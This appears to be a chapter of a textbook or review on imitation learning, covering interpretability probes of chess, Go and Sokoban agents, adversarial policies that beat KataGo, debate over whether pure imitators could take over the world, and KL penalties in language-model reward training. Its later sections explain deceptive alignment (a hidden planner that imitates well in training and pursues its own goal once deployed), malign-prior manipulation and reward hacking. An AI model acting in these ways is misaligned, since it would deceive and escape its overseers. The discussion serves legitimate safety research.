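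AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the final result. This is a kind of cloning in which the search is the demonstrator. As in DAgger, the positions come from the learner's own games, and they are labeled by a stronger player, in this case the search.

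Dropping the human games removed a limit on the program's strength, but also a human reference for its moves. An observer could explain many of AlphaGo's moves by noting that strong players make them, although this explanation was never complete. The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee surprised both him and the commentators. With AlphaZero, researchers have to discover any resemblance to human play.

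### Testing for human chess concepts

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a handwritten evaluation, and the researchers wrote another 116.

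The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 numbers. If z is the list of these numbers for one position, the probe computes

estimate = w · z + b.

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that make the estimates most accurate, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that it has to find the concept in the network's activity and cannot work it out for itself. Each probe trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers then scored it on new positions, usually with this measure:

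r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error from always guessing the average)

If the two totals are 25 and 100, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights to check that any success was due to what AlphaZero had learned.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. The network came to prefer standard opening moves at around the same time. The researchers also predicted the network's value estimate from the number of each kind of piece on the board. After 128,000 steps, the pieces' relative values were close to those beginners learn. King safety and mobility became important later than piece values.

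Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, noticed a similar order before seeing these results, when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 misjudged what pieces were worth, while the main difference between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. Because he judged only the games, his observations are a useful check on the probes, which used only the network's activity.

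Some of the results change when a network is retrained. Experts consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, about equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero's network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and in the remaining two it gave the other a probability nearly as high. Maze agents also ended up with different preferences when only the random seed changed.

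### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe may detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues found a likely example in the errors of their probe for Stockfish's overall score. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated White too highly in 12, and in all of these White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score does not need to include a capture that is about to happen, because Stockfish's search will find it. AlphaZero's network apparently does take the capture into account, so the probe had found something somewhat different from Stockfish's score.

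A probe may also detect information that the network does not use. For example, probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last layer, and the measure contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's value estimate.

An intervention could settle the matter, but concepts in chess are hard to change one at a time. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to a square where the opponent can't capture it also leaves the king in check, so two concepts change. A researcher could edit the network's activity instead, but this may produce values that no real position would, and the output may then be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues tried neither kind of intervention and say that their probes measure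 only correlation.

### Grandmasters learn from the machine

A probe can find only a concept that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have, and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The machine thus became the demonstrator. Their method works as follows:

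1. They collect positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves, since these are likely to involve advanced ideas.
2. For each position, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with worse ones that it considered. They look for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, for which v · z is at least as high along the chosen continuation as along the worse ones, at every step. This v is a candidate concept.
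3. They find other positions where the same v separates the chosen continuation from a worse one. These become puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.
4. They train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely finds the solutions, on some of the puzzles and test it on the rest. They keep concepts that it can learn this way.
5. They keep a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games do.

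The fourth step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain after both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

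| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position so much that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two after studying.

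Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12, which looks too small. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the ordinary standard error across concepts would be at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but by a much narrower margin.

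Scores may also have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the first set prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the puzzles with randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. A second group of grandmasters who studied such positions would have provided the same check for people.

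The grandmasters saw a few good moves and had to infer the reason for them, like a machine that learns from human demonstrations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. A player who learns to find AlphaZero's moves may still be unable to explain them to someone who has to decide whether to trust the program.

### Looking ahead inside a chess network

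AlphaZero's search examines future moves explicitly. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network can consider future moves without search. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with the search switched off. The network processes each position only once, yet it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might play this well by recognising promising patterns on the current board, without representing any future moves.

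The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. To find the knight move, a player has to notice that h4 will matter two moves later, counting each side's turn as a move.

Leela's network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could intervene on one square at a time. They made a copy of each puzzle with a small alteration, such as an added piece, that changed the best move. They chose alterations that affected Leela's network strongly and the weaker network very little. They then ran Leela's network on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. This method, called activation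 patching, resembles replacing the cheese-tracking grids in the maze agent.

In the tenth of the 15 layers, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no obvious role in the puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to only 37 per cent.

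They also found a path that the information takes. Attention weights in this kind of network control how much information passes from one square to another, and one weight in the twelfth layer governs the flow from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than setting the other 4,095 weights in the same group to zero together. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

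This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes, because the patching links the future square to the network's choice of move. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. Their results were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In many of their puzzles the two squares were the same, because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece.

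*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the chess network it studied can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles for which the network finds the solution partway through its layers and then drops it. The paper concludes that learned preferences for moves that are usually good can override working look-ahead. Someone who found the correct continuation in the middle layers would then be wrong about which move the network plays.

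### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. Because the player can't pull boxes, a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish, so it helps to plan before acting.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in search and no model of the game's rules. Its memory carries information from one step to the next. The researchers trained probes to read, for every square of the level, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the route the agent is going to take and the paths of the boxes.

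The researchers could watch the plan develop as the network processed the level. It seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time, with several parts developing in parallel. They then used the directions that the probes had found to insert a different plan into the agent's memory. In levels with a short route and a long one, for example, they could make the agent take the long one. The agent followed the edited plan, so it uses the information that the probes had found.

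The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to process them before its first move. It began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the plans appeared, which is further evidence that the plans help it play.

Taufeeque and others found that an agent of the same type sometimes walks in circles before it starts pushing boxes. This apparent fault gives the network more processing steps in difficult levels. When the researchers provided extra steps at the start, the agent circled less. Their probes also predicted the agent's future moves, and edits based on the probes controlled what it did next.

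Of the methods described so far, reading the agent's plan comes closest to warning of a mistake before it happens. An engineer who sees in the plan that a box is heading for a corner can stop the agent before the push. However, the researchers knew what form a Sokoban plan would take, because squares and directions describe everything that can happen in the game. It is much less obvious what to probe for in a robot that folds laundry. A readable plan can also be based on a misjudgement, as happens in Go.

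### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd play

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly through self-play and is much stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversary does not play Go well. In its best-known strategy, it lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses the game when the ring is captured. Its estimated chance of winning stays high until shortly before the loss. The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

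Self-play makes this kind of gap likely because the program trains only on positions that arise when it plays itself. Two strong programs gain little by letting such rings form, so these positions hardly ever appear in training. An opponent that deliberately steers towards them creates a distribution shift that ordinary games would almost never produce.

No probe, saliency map or other inspection method seems to have predicted this weakness in published work. Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent against KataGo. A probe would have had trouble finding it even if the researcher had chosen a sensible concept. Suppose a researcher had used a probe to test whether KataGo's network represents which groups are safe from capture, and one test position in 10,000 contained a ring. The probe could be wrong about every ring and still be 99.99 per cent accurate. McGrath and colleagues drew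 their chess positions from human games, which would rarely include the strange positions that an adversary might create.

Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained on games against the adversary. In 2024 Tom Tseng, one of Wang's co-authors, and others tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds in which the program and its adversary each trained against the other, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but each time the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, it learned to win, usually with another version of the ring.

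## The proposal to build AI that only imitates people

Go programs such as KataGo learn by trying to win, without demonstrations of how a person would respond to a strange position. Some researchers have proposed building very capable AI that instead predicts what a person would do and then does it. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion that Michael Cohen started in 2019, sketches how this could work. Groups of people would take turns at a computer, doing tasks such as writing code, monitoring other machines and managing staff. A network would learn to predict their keystrokes, and developers would then run many fast copies of it. Cohen hoped that enough copies could stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

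### Why a takeover would be a bad imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in detail that such systems would be safe. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would let everyone die. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a poor imitation of a person, so training an imitator to be more accurate should make such behaviour less likely. Training on reward may make it more likely, because taking control can be a good way to get more reward. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators separately.

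In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader named Matthew objected that people may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't. Some might well do it if they could, and history can't show how people would use such power because no one has had it. This is a fair criticism of the argument as a claim about motives. But a faithful imitator would copy people's limits too, since it outputs only what a person would have typed. Matthew thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't be very powerful, though he doubts that weakness is a sound basis for safety in the long run.

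Ordinary errors seem unlikely to overturn the argument. An imitator may occasionally take a harmful action that no person would take, and one such error could cause a serious accident. Training may not prevent this, because rare errors hardly raise the cloning loss. But taking over the world would require a long series of well-chosen actions. If ten of these each had an independent chance of one in a million, the chance of all ten would be 1 in 10⁶⁰. Compounding error can make further errors more likely, but it doesn't direct them towards a goal. The serious objections therefore describe something that would direct an imitator's errors towards a common goal.

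Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. Three of them are easy to summarise:

| Objection | How the danger would arise | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices seeks control of the world so that it can use all available resources to predict better. | This part only needs to model how its choices affect the current computation. Modelling their effects on the outside world would be more complicated and would not help it predict. |
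| Character destiny (Gwern Branwen, 2022) | A system that imitates text treats its own output as the story of an AI that takes over, and continues the story. | Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would produce fiction and not a workable plan. |
| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023) | To imitate people who plan, the system must be able to plan, and its planning part discovers that control over people helps with its goals. | People plan in a limited, rather lazy way. Computing a plan in order to predict someone is also different from carrying it out. |

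The other three come from David Krueger, Paul Christiano, and Evan Hubinger and others.

### Learning to plan without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people's decisions partly come from planning, a flexible network biased towards simple explanations should learn to plan when it is trained to imitate them. But it probably won't plan exactly as people do. For example, it might learn to plan without a limit on how far ahead it looks, and such a planner could find that gaining power helps with almost any goal.

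Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection is that "achieve this" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". They reply that the recordings contradict the simpler rule, because no person has ever prepared for a task by first taking over the world. The simpler rule also can't apply to just a few kinds of task, because a model that acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in the rest would be more complicated than one that always acts like a person.

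Suppose the unlimited planner is so simple that it starts out 1,000 times as probable as a human-like one, and each recorded decision is twice as probable under the human-like one. After 10 decisions, the two are about equally probable. After 30, the human-like planner is about a million times as probable.

When Cohen made a similar argument in *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called it very good but was unsure whether it settled the matter. A neural network doesn't keep a list of explanations and weigh them against one another. Krueger suggested that it may learn in jumps, discovering planning in general before it discovers the limits of human planning. It could be dangerous in the period between those two discoveries.

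A network that learns from a fixed set of recordings takes no actions until training ends, so this phase matters only if developers stop training too early or let the network act during training, as in DAgger. A more lasting problem is that the recordings may fit both explanations equally well, as with the coin and the wall in CoinRun. For example, if every recorded task ends within a day, a person planning a day ahead may press the same keys as a person planning a month ahead.

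Cohen and Hutter's reply works well against an extreme planner, which would have tried to gain power even in a short task. The reply is weaker against a planner that looks only somewhat further ahead than people do, though such a planner would also be less dangerous. Krueger had himself said that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless and that he was very uncertain how much the problem mattered.

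### Deceptive explanations inside a predictor

Christiano's objection concerns an idealised predictor that assigns a probability to every computer program that could have produced its data. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the program's initial probability. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, favours short programs, however long they take to run.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists programs that would correctly predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from the beginning of time. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in the inhabitants' simulation.

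In 2016 Christiano argued that the predictor might give significant weight to programs of the fourth kind. If the inhabitants reproduced the predictor's data correctly for long enough, it would come to rely on their output. At an important moment they could then output something no person would type, such as instructions for an AI that serves their interests.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation is longer than it needs to be. The inhabitants don't know which data the predictor has, so they have to choose at random from all the worlds that would be worth influencing. A program could make the same random choice without any inhabitants. If leaving them out saves 20 bits, the shorter program starts out about a million times as probable. Both programs must still specify which world the data come from and where in that world, so this part of their length doesn't favour either.

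Christiano and Cohen debated the point in 2021, in the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* Christiano imagined a civilisation that studies the problem for billions of years. Even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that it would try to influence predictors, that would add 7 bits to the description of its behaviour. It could also produce signals that a short program would pick up, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, whereas the output of one particular camera on Earth is hard to specify.

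Cohen answered that the inhabitants can't observe how the program containing them writes its output. If 80 instructions each have three possible effects on the output, there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, and guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. Christiano responded that the inhabitants could ignore the rules they can't influence and target many of the others at once.

The two did not reach agreement, and the answer depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write. The question seems to matter little for existing systems. A real network has limited computing time and can't simulate a universe, and Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the AI that people will end up building. In a discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, one participant argued that the danger also requires that using such a predictor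 be harder than understanding it well enough to control it, as the simulated inhabitants would have to do. Another replied that such differences in difficulty are very common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

### A hidden planner that waits

In 2019 Hubinger and others described how a network might behave well in training for the wrong reason, which they called deceptive alignment. According to Cohen and Hutter, their examples concern agents trained on reward. Adapted to imitation, the argument runs as follows:

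1. Training produces a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner works out that it is in training, and that training will change it if the network imitates people badly.
3. It therefore makes the network imitate people well.
4. Once developers deploy the network, the planner pursues its own goal.

Training could not tell this network from an honest imitator, because both predict the recorded actions equally well.

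Cohen and Hutter's first reply addresses the second step. Each of the network's computations ends with a prediction, and the planner never observes how its choices affect the outside world. The planner can work well without representing that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist after the next update. Such a representation makes the planner more complicated, so training is less likely to produce it than the argument assumes.

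Their second reply is that the planner could not stop training from overwriting it. Some other part of the network must compute what a person would do, and during training the planner only has to approve the result. A component that always approved would do equally well. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, so it should gradually repurpose the planner's weights. They compare the planner to an unused skill. If a network learns to recognise artists from audio and subjects from images, and then trains only on images, it slowly loses the ability to recognise artists.

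They don't consider this reply conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The reply also assumes that training keeps changing the planner. If small changes to the planner's weights never affect its approval, the cloning loss barely changes them, and the planner might persist for a long time. A weight penalty like the one in DQfD would weaken it faster.

Neither side supports its case with experiments on imitators. Hubinger and others claimed only that deceptive alignment could happen, and Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that pure imitation is unlikely to produce it. They leave open the more ordinary possibility that an imitator behaves better when watched because the people it imitates do.

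### When the best mimic always fails

An imitator can also go wrong without any hidden goal. Christiano's *Against mimicry* explains the appeal of a system that never does anything its user wouldn't do, then argues that a real machine can't meet this standard. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

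The developers might look for the robot policy with the lowest KL(robot, person). If the robot always fails, this is

1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats.

If the AI takes 10 seconds to succeed even once in a thousand attempts, the result is infinite, because the person never takes 10 seconds. The best mimic by this measure therefore knocks the blocks over every time.

Swapping the order doesn't help. KL(person, robot), which the cloning loss estimates, is infinite for every policy the robot can carry out, because none of them ever stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, so it can't rank them. Another option is to make the robot hard to tell from the person. A judge would see one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and say whose it was. If the robot always fails, the best possible judge is right 97.5 per cent of the time. The best judge is right just as often if the robot fails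 5 per cent of the time and otherwise succeeds slowly, so this measure doesn't favour the useful robot either.

Christiano prefers to respond by having the robot maximise an objective, such as an inferred reward or a person's rating of how well the robot reproduced the intended behaviour. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly, but the developers could no longer be sure that it would do only what the person would do.

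Cohen replied in *Just Imitate Humans?* that an imitator will at least learn everything people do that it is able to learn. He added that people who want it to just solve the task are asking for a more capable kind of safe AI, which would be better if anyone could build it. His reply is more convincing for office work than for robots, because a computer can press any key that a person can. However, a network may be able to reproduce a programmer's bad code but not the good code, in which case it would have the same problem as a robot that can copy only some of a person's movements.

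### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes an imitator that has already learned to imitate well. Three years earlier, Cohen and colleagues had designed one that is cautious from its first action onwards. It keeps many models of the demonstrator, each with a probability of being the right one, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

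1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the credible ones. A model is credible if its probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any credible model assigns.
3. It takes each action with this lowest probability. These numbers usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

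Suppose two credible models predict how an office worker will deal with an email. The first gives a probability of 0.9 to answering it and 0.1 to deleting it, and the second gives 0.6 and 0.4. The AI takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it answers with probability 0.6, deletes with probability 0.1, and asks the worker with the remaining 0.3. If it asks and the worker deletes the email, the odds of the second model against the first quadruple.

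If the first model is right, the imitator deletes the email by itself with probability 0.1. The worker also deletes it in a tenth of the cases in which the imitator asks, which adds 0.03. The total is 0.13, compared with 0.1 if the worker had handled every email. In general, as long as the right model is among the credible ones, an action's total probability is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it multiplied by 1 plus the chance of asking, so an action that the demonstrator would never take does not happen.

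The main theorem extends this from single actions to sequences of events. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. An imitator that always asked the demonstrator would satisfy this guarantee trivially, but another theorem shows that the chance of asking tends towards zero. Unlike DAgger's guarantee, the theorems don't require an environment that restarts.

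They require that one of the models is exactly right and that the designers set α well below that model's initial probability, which they have to estimate. The authors acknowledge that having an exactly right model is often unrealistic. The main theorem also assumes that neither the demonstrator nor the rest of the world reacts to whether a person or the imitator chose an action. The demonstrator has to remain available because the imitator never completely stops asking.

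A related theorem limits KL(imitator, demonstrator). In the block example, KL divergence in this order favoured failure. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the imitator can take every action the demonstrator can.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a made-up travel agency. Three clients ask for restaurants, and the demonstrator answers each request with four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, the chance of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits if the recommendations fit someone else's tastes more than 100 times as well as their own. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Requests arrive in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent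 of requests.

The theorem's guarantee is far weaker than this result. With the numbers from the travel agency and all models equally probable at the start, its upper limit on the probability of a bad event is greater than 1, so it rules out nothing. The limit is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is a decimal point followed by more than ten billion billion zeros. The theorem explains why caution helps, but it doesn't provide a usable accident rate.

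Half a million models are few enough to check, but modeling a general demonstrator requires far more. Cohen and colleagues suggest using every program that runs within a certain time limit, which makes the imitator computable in principle. But there are about 10³⁰ programs just 100 bits long, which is too many to check in practice, and a realistic model of a person would be much longer.

Designers can approximate the method by training several networks and having the system ask for help when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and others in which a similar rule made an imitator more robust. The protection depends on at least one network being right. If the coin is beside the wall in every recording, all the networks may learn to run right. They would then agree even after someone moved the coin, and the system would run past it without asking for help.

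### Whether imitation can keep up

Jan Leike and others argued in 2018 that imitation would not stay competitive with other ways of training agents. Results from games support this view. AlphaGo Zero beat a version of AlphaGo that had started from human games, and policies that only copied people did far worse than people in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An imitator can improve on its demonstrators by working faster, and Christiano suggests having it imitate a person who already has an AI assistant. But running many fast copies also weakens the safety argument, because no recording shows how a person would behave with that much capacity. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do more than 270 years of one person's work in a day.

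Critics in *Just Imitate Humans?* also pointed out that an imitator has to learn how people behave in detail, including habits that don't matter to the task, while an agent trained on reward can ignore whatever doesn't help it. Dangerous agents might therefore arrive before imitators good enough to guard against them. Cohen replied that an agent would need a good model of people's strategic thinking to take over the world, so it would have to learn much of the same information. The critics only partly agreed, because such an agent could manage with a rough idea of what people value, while a safe imitator would need a more accurate one.

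Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a further problem in 2025. People keep learning for weeks and months as they work on something new, but a network trained by imitation and then frozen does not. Developers could add a way for it to keep learning, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover the result. In Byrnes's example, an agent learns *Pac-Man* from people who are kind to the ghosts, then continues to learn from the game's score and soon stops being kind to them.

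In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes rejects the idea that an AI trained only to imitate people could learn to learn as they do. He imagines a language model that has never encountered linear algebra and is given textbooks on it as part of its input. Each idea in the books builds on earlier ones. A person would come to understand them over weeks as her brain changed, but the model's weights stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the books again for every word it writes. Byrnes predicts that it would fail however many notes it made for itself, because it would have to make sense of the notes too.

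Another participant replied that good notes could give the model a shortcut, since it could write down each new idea in a form that is easy for it to take in later. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment testing this. Someone else mentioned a method from February 2026 that quickly converts documents into changes to a model's weights. If the method works well enough, it might solve the capability problem, but the new learning would not come from imitation, so developers would need a separate reason to think it safe.

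Developers of language models already combine imitation with training on reward. Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation doesn't cover these models, and limiting their KL divergence from a model that only imitates people doesn't reliably make them as safe as that model.

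## Language models trained on human examples and then on reward

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train one in three stages:

1. The network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages and books. This is behavioural cloning, with everyone who wrote the text as the demonstrator.
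2. It trains in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers. This stage is called fine-tuning.
3. It writes its own answers, a program or a second network scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores in the third stage often come from a reward model trained on comparisons, like the one in the Atari experiments. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises such a reward may exploit the reward model's errors, so developers typically subtract a penalty:

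objective = reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The reference is often the model from the second stage. Training software usually estimates the KL divergence one token at a time, as the logarithm of the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats, multiplied by β, to the penalty.

The penalty can speed up learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that in simple environments, an agent kept close to a cloned policy needs about a tenth as much practice when it has ten times as many good demonstrations. The safety argument for the penalty is that if imitating people is safe, as Cohen and Hutter argue, then staying close to an imitator should be safe too.

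### With and without example answers

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek left out the second stage when it trained R1-Zero, taking the model straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). R1-Zero earned reward for correct final answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

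For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm gave each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

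R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To correct this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in stages that alternated between training on example answers and training on reward.

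| Model | Training after text prediction | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reward only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand example answers | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | Then reward for reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | Then more examples, including writing | 78.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
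| R1, final | Then reward for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

Guo and colleagues argue that example answers can limit a model, because people often leave out steps such as checking their work. The fairest test compares R1-Zero with the second stage of R1, since both had trained on reward for reasoning. R1-Zero did better in mathematics and science but worse in coding, so the evidence is mixed. Training also rewarded the second-stage model for keeping to one language, which the researchers found slightly lowers performance. The examples helped most with following instructions, which a reward for correct answers does little to improve.

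R1-Zero had also learned a great deal from people before it was trained on reward. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random moves.

The researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found these models prone to reward hacking. They had no reliable rule for scoring answers to general questions, so they used reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

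### How much the penalty restrains a model

DeepSeek used the KL penalty for both models, but with a β of only 0.001. If a correct answer is worth 1 point in the formula above, a departure of 20 nats subtracts 0.02 points. This comparison is rough because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards, but a penalty that small is unlikely to stop a model from doing something that earns a lot of reward.

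DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so by the end the penalty measured its distance from a model that had already gone through about 10,000 steps of reward training. A penalty with a moving reference limits how quickly the model changes, but not how far it ends up from the model that imitated people.

Since then, published methods have varied in their use of the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics. *Euston* (2026), which trains a small model to reject false mathematical statements, again uses 0.001 and acknowledges that this leaves the model a lot of freedom to change. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) drops the penalty, citing recent practice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because the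 reference model would not fit in the memory of the two available processors. In *GLM-5* (2026), the training objective for coding and search tasks contains only each attempt's reward minus the group's average.

The main reason to keep the penalty is quality. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often ends in incoherent text. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty keeps a model factual and its confidence in line with its accuracy, but that models trained without it improve more in mathematics. The penalty also does not always prevent a collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that it only delayed the decline of code-writing models rewarded for being confident in their own answers.

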